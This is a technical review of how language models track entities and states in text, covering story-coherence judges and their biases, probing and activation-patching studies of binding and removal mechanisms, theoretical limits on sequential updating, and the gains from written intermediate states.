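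Six open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, assigned the critical sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version. A probe of their activations at the end of that sentence identified the incoherent version 80% to 96% of the time. Their answers distinguished the two versions much less reliably. On a coherence scale from 1 to 7, Qwen2.5-7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. Asking for "true" or "false" instead didn't help.

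The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples and applied to exactly the right sentence. Its accuracy dropped to between 60% and 82% by the end of the story. It may also have detected surprise, since a cheeseburger is unexpected for a vegetarian but not impossible. Even so, the results support having judges examine a story passage by passage, as WSE-bench does, instead of asking for one verdict at the end.

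The internal signals were stronger when an event clashed with its setting, such as old jeans at a formal restaurant, than when a character acted against an established trait. Human reading times showed no such difference. If judges share this weakness, they will detect contradictions of general knowledge more easily than contradictions of facts that exist only in the story, such as where Mara left the key.

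### Biases that change a ranking

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every writer, and the two sum to more than 100%, its mistakes don't change the expected ranking. They do shift the measured rates and shrink the differences between them, which can make small gaps hard to distinguish from sampling error. With the judge from the earlier example, true rates of 1% and 5% would be measured on average as 5.75% and 8.75%, so a fivefold difference would look like a factor of about 1.5. Even a writer that made no contradictions would average 5%.

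A ranking can reverse when the judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the text. Suppose model A has a true contradiction rate of 5% and model B has one of 8%, and the judge's specificity is 95% for both. If the judge finds 80% of A's contradictions but only 40% of B's, A's observed rate is 8.75% and B's is 7.8%, so B looks more consistent than A.

Wan and Chen found that judges report too few errors in very long stories, which favours models that write at length. Style could also favour some models, if one states locations plainly and another leaves them to inference. Ma and colleagues compared the three NCP-Bench auditors on only one narrator, so their comparison doesn't show whether a different auditor would change the ranking. Four of the six narrators had fact-conflict rates between 64% and 68%, so small differences in how an auditor treats them could change their order.

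A judge's ranking may also depend on whether it generated the text it is tested on. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations, one of which contained a planted flaw such as a self-contradiction. The judge had to pick the better conversation, find the turn with the flaw and name its type. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had generated but seventh on those generated by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own conversations and eleventh on GPT-5.5's, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed.

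That experiment ranks judges rather than writers, and the bias could work either way in a story benchmark. A judge might recognise its own model's errors more easily, or it might miss them because it loses track at the same points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is both a judge and a contestant in WSE-bench. Chen and colleagues hid the writers' names from the judges, but this doesn't prevent a bias that comes from the text itself. Two other judges can outvote DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which limits the effect of any bias. Planting the same errors in stories by every contestant and measuring the judge's sensitivity separately for each contestant would test for the bias directly.

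## What happens inside the model

A model that gives the wrong location for Mara's key may have failed to register the last move, or it may have registered the move and used the old location anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In chatbots, they don't copy information from later tokens to earlier ones. If a story says a key is in the red box and Tom later moves the key, the vectors for "red box" in the first sentence can't change to reflect the move. The model predicts the next word from the last token's vector.

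### Probes and activation patching

A probe tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. In the usual set-up, which Jin and Rinard (2024) describe in *Latent Causal Probing*, researchers run a model on labelled texts and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations. For the key story, they could write thousands of versions, record the vector at the final full stop of each, train the classifier to predict which box the key is in, and then test it on new stories. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each possible answer and choose the answer with the highest sum.

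If a linear probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a simple form, but the model may not use it. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* describes an early case in which probes had recovered part of the world state from language models, but the models' own predictions suggested that the models were either not capturing that state or not using it.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in its activations to produce an answer. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy activations from one run into the same place in the other, and check whether the answer changes. Suppose the key ends up in the green box in the first text and in the blue box in the second. If copying one activation vector from the second run into the first changes the answer from "green" to "blue", that vector influences the answer. If the answer stays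 the same, the model may still have the same information elsewhere.

### How a model links an object to its container

Before a model can follow changes, it has to keep track of which object goes with which box. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this problem, known as binding, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* One of their texts says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a shared marker, a binding ID, to the vectors of each matching pair:

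Alice + ID 0, France + ID 0, Bob + ID 1, Thailand + ID 1

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the same ID as Bob.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the binding IDs of the two countries but leaving the countries themselves unchanged. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they also swapped the IDs of the two people, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors of the same size had no effect. They found binding IDs in all sufficiently large models of two families, but in one question-answering task the model used a different method.

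In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B does the box task when given only the opening description and no operations. They found 72 attention heads that could match the full model's accuracy of 66% on their own. These heads pass along the queried box's position in the list, and the last group uses that position to fetch the object from where the text mentions it. Versions of the model with extra training on arithmetic scored 82%, and the same heads accounted for most of that accuracy, so the training had mainly strengthened a mechanism the model already had.

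Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. In simplified form, the model answers a question about Carla's cup in three steps:

1. As it reads the story, it stores an address with "coffee", which records that this drink goes with the second person and the second container.
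2. As it reads the question, it forms a matching pointer at the last token.
3. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink.

The evidence comes from a patching experiment on Llama-3-70B. The correct answer to the original story was "coffee". A second story had the people in reverse order and different drinks, and its correct answer was "tea". When the researchers copied the last token's vector from the second run into the first at a middle layer, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The vector evidently contained a position, and "beer" was the drink at that position in the original story. Copying from a late layer produced "tea", so by then the model had retrieved the word. The researchers found the same mechanism in a 405-billion-parameter model.

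One proposed explanation is that models learn this method because they can't predict which question will follow. Storing addresses takes less computation than working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

Position in the list becomes less reliable as a signal when lists are long. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". With 20 pairs, position worked well at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour in the middle. There, the models relied more on two other signals, one that identifies the pair containing the word in the question and one that points directly to the answer. A formula combining all three signals gave predictions 95% similar to those of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 44% for position alone.

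A blurred position signal tended to favour neighbouring pairs. In the box task, such an error would place an object from a neighbouring box in the queried box. If the model also gave the correct contents of the neighbouring box, it would have put the same object in two boxes.

### No running record of all the boxes

Tang and colleagues asked how a model handles changes to the contents of the boxes. It could keep a record of every box and update it after each operation, or it could leave the information where it is in the text and work out the contents of one box when a question requires them.

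They looked for such a record in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. The texts came from a version of the seven-box task and ended with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". For each of 100 possible objects, they trained linear probes on the vector at that final "the". These were the results for CodeLlama-13B on objects that the text had mentioned:

| Probe | What it had to determine | Accuracy | Chance |
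|---|---|---|---|
| Global | which box the object is in, if any | below 0.3 | about 0.12 |
| Local | whether the object is in the queried box | nearly 0.9 | about 0.5 |

Other probes could detect which objects the text had mentioned, so the vector contained some information about the whole text, but that information was not organised by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The global score is low enough to fit a model that has worked out only one box. Suppose someone knows the contents of the queried box and guesses among the other six boxes for everything else. If no objects have left the boxes, that person would be right about

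1/7 + 6/7 × 1/6 = 2/7 ≈ 29%

of the time, on average.

The local score is less impressive than the comparison with chance suggests. An object can be in only one of the seven boxes, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be right about 86% of the time if every box were queried equally often. The local probes' results for objects that were in the box are better evidence. At the final "the", the probes found 63% of these objects, and 57% of their "yes" predictions were right. At the box number two words earlier, the figures were 36% and 9%. The contents therefore became much easier to read after the model had processed the question.

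Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model updates a box's contents as it reads each operation. If it did, a probe at the box number in each operation should be able to recover the contents so far. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes found 29% of the objects in the box, and 13% of their positive predictions were correct. The model could instead have applied the operations in order across its layers after reading the question. Earlier states of the box would then have been easiest to recover from earlier layers, but they weren't.

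The researchers infer that the models collect the relevant pieces of text in parallel when they reach the question. For the key story, the activations would then contain something closer to a list of moves than a table with one current location.

Oh and Demberg (2026) reached a similar conclusion by patching four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, and the text then swaps the contents. The models kept the original links between boxes and contents rather than linking the sock to Box R. When asked about Box R, they used the swap to redirect the question to Box S, then retrieved "sock" from where the text first mentioned it. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full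 model and 34% for random sets of heads of the same size.

### How a removed object disappears everywhere

When an operation puts an object in a box, the models link the object to the box much as they do in the opening description. Removal is harder to study because the correct answer leaves an object out. Tang and colleagues therefore compared the scores that CodeLlama-13B gave to possible next words with and without a removal sentence.

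When an object was removed from the box in the question, it dropped in the ranking relative to the other objects, as expected. It also dropped, but by less, when it was removed from a different box. This suggested that the model was marking the object as removed without sufficiently tracking which box it had been removed from.

A probe could read such a "remove tag" at two places in the removal sentence, the object's name and the box number. The researchers then erased the tag at each place in turn. Erasing it at the object's name often made the model mention the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect, even though the probe had been more accurate there.

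A tag on the word "hat" suppresses the hat in every box. The original box task could not reveal this weakness because no two objects had the same name and a removed object never came back, so suppressing the removed object everywhere always gave the right result.

Suppose a pill is in Box 0 and a hat is in Box 3, and the text says, "Remove the hat from Box 0." There is no hat in Box 0, so nothing changes, and "Box 3 contains the" should still continue with "hat". But the removal sentence tags "hat", which lowers the word's score in the answer about Box 3 as well. If the effect is strong enough, the model outputs a different word.

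Tang and colleagues predicted failures in three situations and tested each with 300 texts:

- *Removal from the wrong box.* This is the case of the hat.
- *Two objects with the same name.* Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. The question is about Box 3.
- *An object that returns.* The text removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. The question is about Box 0.

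The first two columns of results give the share of answers that wrongly left out the object. The last two give the share of these failures that the researchers repaired by erasing the tag at one layer.

| Situation | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two objects with the same name | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
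| An object that returns | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The repairs are stronger evidence for the tag than the failures, because CodeLlama-13B often leaves objects out for other reasons. When an operation added an object to a box that already contained something, the model usually named either the old contents or the new object, rarely both. The repair rates are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer worked best. Llama-3.1-70B's 50% repair rate for returning objects is based on only a handful of failures.

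In the hat example, a reader might also assume that the writer got the box number wrong and meant to remove the hat from Box 3, in which case leaving the hat out would be reasonable. The example with two pills avoids this ambiguity because its instruction makes sense as written, and both models still failed often.

Errors about objects that were removed and later returned were harder to repair in CodeLlama-13B, probably because the model also has to recognise that the return came after the removal. Erasing the tag doesn't provide that information. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed on these cases, so a tag that suppresses objects everywhere doesn't necessarily prevent a larger model from handling a later return.

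### What this means for contradiction rates

The findings of Tang and colleagues suggest why a model's answers might contradict each other, although they didn't measure whether the answers agree. If a model read every answer correctly from one record, the answers would have to agree, but they might not if it assembles each answer separately. For example, it could use different sentences of the key story to answer a question about the red box and a question about the green box.

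The model can assemble each answer separately without contradicting itself. It applies the same method to the same text each time, so it can make the same mistake in every answer. For example, if the remove tag suppressed the pill in both boxes, the model would answer that neither box contains the pill. Those answers would be consistent with each other, even though they contradict the text.

Leaving the peach out of every box also doesn't create a contradiction by itself. A contradiction would appear only if the model placed the peach in a box when answering another question, for example by answering "Box 0" when asked where the peach is. Even then, the researcher would have to treat the model's list for Box 0 as complete, since "Box 0 contains the apple" doesn't rule out a peach.

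Removal from the wrong box is more likely to produce contradictions. If the model wrongly removes the hat, the only object in Box 3, it must still name something to complete "Box 3 contains the". If it says "pill" and also correctly says that Box 0 contains the pill, the two answers conflict because there is only one pill. The published scores fit this pattern. Only 61% to 63% of the objects that the models named in this situation were right, compared with 85% to 97% in the other two, although nobody checked how often the wrong answers conflicted with answers about other boxes.

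### When the current state is present but unused

A model can also have the right state in its activations and still answer with an outdated one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Context Changes*, using conversations in which users change their preferences about meals, music or learning. For example, a user who asked for gluten-free meals later asks for Mediterranean ones. The researchers trained linear probes on the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at the point where the model begins its answer.

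When the models gave an old preference, they still encoded the update. Probes choosing among 21 candidates assigned the current preference an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama, compared with 3.2% to 6.4% when the labels were randomly reassigned. An earlier study of incoherent stories found a similar gap, in which probes detected a problem that the models' ratings largely missed.

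Guo and colleagues trace the errors to attention. In a simplified model with one layer, the chance of copying a value equals the share of attention it receives. If the current value's attention score exceeds the score of each of k old values by d, its share is

eᵈ ÷ (eᵈ + k)

If the current value and four old values have equal scores, the current value gets a fifth of the attention. Scoring 2 higher than each old value raises its share to about 65%, but with 64 old values the same lead gives it only about 10%. The old values together can therefore get most of the attention even when the current value has the highest score.

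Experiments on real models support this explanation. Qwen gave old values a larger share of its attention when it answered wrongly. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, disabling the attention heads that promoted old values corrected 38.4% of the stale answers, while disabling random sets of heads corrected 8.7%. Redirecting attention to the current value corrected most stale answers in several model families and preserved nearly all the already correct answers.

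These findings are compatible with Tang and colleagues' account. The probes read the current preference after the model processed a question about it, so their success doesn't show that the model kept a record of every preference throughout the conversation.

### Layers that help or harm

Vashistha and colleagues used interventions to look for the layers behind errors on PragWorld, their test with small edits to conversations. One method resembles the patching experiments above. They copied a layer's activations from the edited conversation into the original one and measured

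P(edited answer | original, patched) − P(edited answer | original)

where the edited answer is the correct answer to the edited version. A large increase means that the copied activations carry much of the effect of the edit.

In one example, this probability jumped between layers 16 and 17 in a version of Phi-3.5-mini fine-tuned on similar conversations. In another, it jumped between layers 14 and 15 in the fine-tuned Phi and Qwen models, while in both versions of Llama it rose early and then fell sharply between layers 15 and 16. These are individual conversations, so they can't show that a particular layer usually handles edits.

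The second method covered the whole dataset. Besides attention heads, each layer has a component called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. The researchers set its output to zero in one layer at a time. They called a layer useful if accuracy fell and harmful if it rose. In Phi-3.5-mini, layers 2, 9 and 16 were useful, and layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31 were harmful. The harmful layers had the largest effect on conversations in which "and" became "or", and the smallest on those in which two objects traded places.

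The test is too weak to justify these names. A layer counts as harmful even if disabling it corrects only one more answer than it spoils. Disabling a layer could also change the model's preference for "yes" or "no" without affecting how the model tracks entities. Phi-3.5-mini had done much better on "no" items than on "yes" items, so a small shift towards "yes" might have raised its accuracy. Some changes in accuracy may also be side effects of the disruption, because later layers normally never receive a zero from the disabled component.

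Vashistha and colleagues then trained Phi-3.5-mini with a penalty on the output of five harmful layers, and Qwen2.5-7B with an extra reward for useful information in three useful layers. After this training, disabling any single layer in Qwen lowered its accuracy. They had hoped for this result, but it doesn't show that the original layers contained faulty records of the conversations. Testing that would require finding out what information those layers added.

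### What a failed probe does not prove

A linear probe can fail because the model stores the information in a more complicated form or at a different token. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that simulate a pendulum, gives the same warning about its own negative result, since it tested one linear part of the activations and could not rule out that the relevant information was elsewhere.

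The choice of which token to probe is especially important for entity tracking. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) probed the beaker task by reading each beaker's state from the words that first described it. This worked because the models' encoders, BART and T5, let early words take in information from later ones. Tang and colleagues' models can't do this, so a record of the updated state would have to be later in the text. The researchers searched several likely places but may have missed a record spread over many tokens.

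*Lost with a Map* (2026) shows that a probe can miss information that a model uses. In conversations where a value changed, probes could read the old value at its original mention with 87% to 90% accuracy and the new value at its own mention with 89% to 94%. But at the point where the model had to choose between them, the probes could barely identify which value was current. The larger models still became better at choosing the right one. A model that reliably chooses correctly must have the information in some form.

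Tang and colleagues' result also calls for caution because they used prompts without worked examples, and CodeLlama-13B rarely gave the complete contents of a box. After one operation on a non-empty box, it was right only 12.6% of the time. The lack of a running record in a model that mostly fails may be weak evidence about models that succeed. Llama-3.1-70B did better but was still right only 28.8% of the time after one operation, compared with 91.3% when the prompt included two examples. The test for step-by-step processing across layers avoided part of this problem by using only texts that the model had answered correctly.

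Adding examples to the prompt can also change the mechanism. Without examples, removing an object from one box affected objects in neighbouring boxes more than those further away. With two examples, this pattern largely disappeared in CodeLlama-13B but remained in Gemma-2-9B. The tag's wider effect depends less on the particular model, as Tang and colleagues found signs of it in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they compared, including some without special training on code.

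### Newer models and written reasoning

Newer transformers probably link and retrieve objects in the same basic way, since researchers have found this method in several model families and at sizes up to 405 billion parameters. It is much less certain that the newest models also use a remove tag or also lack a running record. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of closed models such as GPT and Claude, so they can only test whether these models make the errors that a given mechanism would cause.

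Guo and colleagues found that some of these errors persist, but only in harder tests. GPT-5 gave the current value in all 36 texts that also contained 256 old values for the same item. But when given logs of 2,048 warehouse and software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered only 9 of 40 questions about the current state. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, though a length limit cut off nine of its replies. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the researchers gave them the final state directly, so the difficulty was working out the state from the history. These results don't show how the models failed. Attention to old values could cause such errors, but so could one mistake early in a long calculation.

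Reasoning in text also changes what the model has to retrieve. If the model writes "the key is now in the green box" before answering, the next step can use that statement of the current location instead of the original moves. Tang and colleagues suggest that this helps because each step covers a shorter stretch of text. The remove tag at the box number became harder for their probes to read as the text grew longer. That tag could in principle restrict the removal to the right box, and shorter steps might preserve it.

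This remains a hypothesis, since they didn't test it on models that reason before answering. The written statements can also be wrong, because the model produces each one by retrieving information from the text so far. If a system discards the reasoning before the next question, the model has to work out the state again and may reach a different answer.

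## Limits on sequential updating and the effect of writing the state down

Mara's key is easy to locate because the last sentence that moves it names the box. Swaps are harder. Suppose that five boxes hold one object each, and a text reports three swaps:

| Instruction | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | key | coin | ring | pen | cup |
| Swap the contents of boxes 1 and 3 | ring | coin | key | pen | cup |
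| Swap the contents of boxes 3 and 5 | ring | coin | cup | pen | key |
| Swap the contents of boxes 2 and 4 | ring | pen | cup | coin | key |

None of the instructions mentions the key. The swap of boxes 3 and 5 moves it only because the key was already in box 3. If that swap had come first, the key would have ended up in box 3 instead of box 5. The reader has to apply the swaps in order, and a longer text means a longer chain of dependent steps. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the number of steps it can carry out in sequence before it answers doesn't grow with the text.

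### What the theory rules out

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use swaps of five objects to state the resulting limit. Earlier work had established it for transformers, and they extended it to S4 and Mamba, two designs that process text more like a running record. No single model of these kinds can give the right answer for every sequence of swaps at every length, if two assumptions hold:

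- The model's numbers have limited precision. For an input of n tokens, each number has at most c log n bits, where c is a constant.
- Two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve the problems in TC⁰, while the circuits for NC¹ may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Most experts believe that NC¹ is larger, but papers from November 2026 still treat this as a conjecture.

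Everything such a model computes in one pass is in TC⁰. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that any problem in NC¹ can be reduced to tracking rearrangements of five objects. If the model could always track five objects correctly in one pass, every problem in NC¹ would therefore also be in TC⁰, and the two classes would be the same.

The argument that a fixed number of layers is not enough to track swapped objects applies only to five or more objects. With three, a fixed number is enough in principle, because the problem reduces to tracking whether the number of swaps is odd or even and keeping a count that restarts after every third step.

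Whether a task belongs to the hard class also depends on its wording. Merrill and colleagues point out that the format of Kim and Schuster's seven-box task does not. Its basic instructions name the object and the box, much like the sentences about Mara's key. This limit therefore does not explain why early models failed on the task.

### Combining swaps in parallel

The limit applies when the same model must handle texts of any length. For a given length, a model with enough layers can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on, instead of working through the swaps one at a time, as long as it keeps the groups in order. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and doubling the number of swaps adds one round.

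In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, then used probes and activation patching to see how the models reached their answers. They found no sign that any model worked through the sequence step by step. Some models combined longer and longer groups of rearrangements from layer to layer. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects, and combined groups of rearrangements to choose among the remaining orders.

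Both kinds of model were accurate on sequences up to about the length of those they were trained on, but accuracy dropped steeply on longer ones. The models that used the odd-or-even shortcut were generally less accurate on longer sequences than the others. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which method a model learned.

Many of these models were trained on ordinary text before they were trained on rearrangements, but Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods to follow situations described in ordinary language. The models that Tang and colleagues examined did gather information in parallel, but only for the box in the question.

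Trained transformers can also perform worse than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers needed more layers as the training sequences got longer, even for a set of rearrangements that a fixed number of layers should be able to handle in principle. A recurrent network, which updates one internal state after each input, needed only one layer at every length.

### When the state sits too deep in the model

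Mozer and colleagues describe a difficulty that can arise in much shorter texts. If each state depends on the previous state and the new input,

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

then a transformer has to compute sₜ in a higher layer than sₜ₋₁. Information flows from lower layers to higher ones, so the lower layers can't use a conclusion that the model reached higher up at an earlier word. With each update the state moves up a little, until no layers are left.

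In one example, Fred takes the day off, packs his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Gemini 2.5 Flash interpreted this as a river bank when asked about footwear, but then answered that Fred was very likely to find an ATM there. An earlier study of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters suggests why. The model resolved "bank" to a river bank only in its deeper layers, so the word was still ambiguous in the shallow layers that processed the later question about the ATM.

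This would explain how a model can contradict itself after a single inference, which the complexity argument can't explain. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from the meaning of one word rather than from moving objects, and Mozer and colleagues write that newer models make this mistake much less often. Running the same layers several times doesn't remove the difficulty, because the state still moves upward at every step. Mozer and colleagues favour recurrent designs, in which a deep layer can pass its result back to a shallow one at the next word.

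### Errors after two or three moves

Many entity tracking failures occur on problems far too short to exhaust a model's layers. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (November 2026), Lee gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model problems that each applied two rearrangements to five items. The model solved 3 of 100 when it had to reply at once and 96 of 100 when it wrote out intermediate steps. Without the steps, it typically gave the latest rearrangement as the final order. Combining two rearrangements is not an obstacle in theory, because it takes one look-up in a 120 × 120 table. Lee also cautions that a result about inputs of unlimited length doesn't establish the cause of errors on short ones.

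Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, used an even easier task. Three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing, and they trade what is in their hands up to ten times. With only three objects the theoretical limit doesn't apply at all. These are some of the results, in per cent, with one sample of 50 problems for each number of trades:

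| Model | No trades | 1 trade | 2 trades | 5 trades | 10 trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 62 | 45 | 31 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason | 100 | 84 | 47 | 35 | 36 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 100 | 100 | 58 | 32 | 24 |
| Llama 3 (70B), told to reason | 100 | 100 | 72 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Always repeating the starting state | 100 | 35 | 40 | 40 | 34 |

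Without reasoning, Llama 3 did no better after five trades than a program that ignored every trade. Reasoning helped Llama 3 a great deal but did little for GPT-3.5, which evidently couldn't track the steps correctly even when it wrote them out.

GPT-4o was probably writing out steps in both conditions, so its two rows differ less than they appear to. Its replies got longer as the number of trades grew, whether or not the prompt told it to reason (the correlations were 0.91 and 0.85). All these models date from 2024 or earlier, although the paper appeared in November 2025.

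### How written steps get round the limit

When the model writes out a state, such as "the key is now in box 3", that text enters the next pass at the lowest layer, so the lower layers can use a state that was computed higher up. The number of sequential steps the model can take then depends on how much it writes, not on how many layers it has.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can track any system with a finite number of states, including the five boxes, if the number of tokens it writes grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number grows only with the logarithm of that length, the gain is slight. Their proof assumes a slightly modified transformer, and it shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer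 with no limit on its writing can in theory carry out any computation that a computer can.

Lee's measurements fit the requirement that writing grow in proportion to the number of swaps. In this test, five people swap rooms in pairs, and the model has to say where everyone ends up. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap at each length. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents with 1,000 swaps. Of the other seven models, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four each, Grok 4.7 solved one, and four models solved none.

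Harder material still defeats strong models that reason. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, sort updates into four levels, which they illustrate with variables in a program:

| Level | Example | What the update requires |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4 | finding the only value |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | finding the latest value |
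| Change relative to the old value | x = x + 5 | knowing the old value |
| Copy or swap | x = y | knowing the current value of another variable |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well at the first two levels but fell to chance on the other two once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Only the swaps belong to the class that the theory rules out for a single pass, so the failures on "x = x + 5" need another explanation.

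Reply length may explain the failures of one model, Opus 5.5. When Lee gave it thirty problems of this relative kind with a limit of 16,384 output tokens, it correctly answered all 17 that it finished and reached the limit on the other 13. GPT-6 Sol finished 28 of its 30 but got only one right. Raising its limit fourfold and its reasoning effort to "high" increased its correct answers to only four.

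### What the written text has to contain

More text doesn't help unless it states where things stand. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained versions of a small Qwen model to solve equations such as

−4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122

One version wrote each operation ("subtract 10 from both sides") followed by the new equation, −4(2x + 13) = −132. Others wrote the new equation less often, and one wrote only the operations. The equation serves as the world state here, because the latest one is enough to continue without the earlier steps.

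The version that always wrote the new equation solved 97.3% of the problems. The version that wrote only operations solved 58.7%, barely more than the 56.4% for a version that answered immediately. Of the operations-only version's correct answers, 16.6% had faulty working, so it often reached its answers in some other way.

A repeat of the experiment used stories about who believes what. In the published example, Nicholas puts a harmonica in a canvas bag and leaves, then Julia moves it to a leather pouch. The model has to say where Nicholas will look for it. The test stories had 20 actions and several objects.

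| What the model wrote before answering | Median length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence, each followed by the current state | 852 | 86.6% |
| Every sentence, each followed by the change it made | 648 | 43.8% |
| Only the sentences that matter for the question | 38 | 69.4% |

The middle row is the important comparison because a list of changes has almost the same content as a list of states, but the model still has to add the changes up at the end. The model that listed changes did much worse than one that only picked out the relevant sentences, despite writing 17 times as much text.

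### A program that keeps the state

A separate program can also keep the record. *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Nye, Tessler and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. GPT-3 wrote simple stories about people who go to places and pick up or drop things. Another call to GPT-3 translated each sentence into a command such as drop(Mary, apple), and the program compared the command with its record. If Daniel was holding the apple, the program rejected the sentence and GPT-3 wrote a new one.

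The program rejected 53.1% of the sentences, including at least one in each of the 50 stories. Not every rejected sentence was a strict contradiction, because the rules also forbade a person to "go" to a room they were already in. On 200 questions about where an object was, GPT-3 alone got 29% right. When GPT-3 only translated the sentences and the program worked out the answers, all 200 answers were right. GPT-3 could therefore interpret each event but often failed to combine them.

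Lee found the same division of labour useful in 2026. Seven models listed the swaps in order, and a program applied them. All seven then solved all five documents with 1,000 swaps, including four models that had solved few or none of the longest room-swap documents by reasoning. The median time for Sonnet 5.5 fell from 136 seconds to 10, partly because the model could read several parts of a document at once. The language model wasn't necessary for texts this regular, since a simple pattern-matching program extracted every swap in under a millisecond.

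### Instructions that change during a conversation

In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested whether a model can keep such a record itself. A user asks for short texts and keeps changing the rules, first asking for bullet points, then for a limit of 80 words, then for no more bullet points. Some conversations include an unrelated request before the user returns to the task. The entity is the set of rules, and its state is which rules are in force. A model that still uses bullet points after the user has dropped them is acting on a stale state. Programs check every reply, so the scores don't depend on a judge.

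Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters obeyed 88.7% of the active rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. As in Kawada's test, forgetting need not account for the whole decline, because conversations started with one or two rules and could later have three at once. The model also went on following 10.9% of the withdrawn rules that the researchers counted. (They left out rules that a reply could easily satisfy by accident.)

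Varshney and Yadav then told the model to write down the current rules before each reply. Everything got worse:

| | Plain conversation | With a self-written record |
|---|---|---|
| Active rules obeyed | 79.3% | 58.7% |
| Withdrawn rules still followed | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Conversations without any mistake | 27.5% | 8.8% |

The written record was exactly right only 0.3% of the time. It omitted rules and included rules the user had never given, and its list of withdrawn rules was always empty.

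They therefore trained the model in three stages. They first trained it to summarise the rules and write replies consistent with a correct summary. Next they trained it on its own output, using only turns where both the summary and the reply had passed every check. Finally, they trained it on pairs of its own replies to make the better reply in each pair more likely. In most pairs, one reply followed a withdrawn rule and the other was entirely correct.

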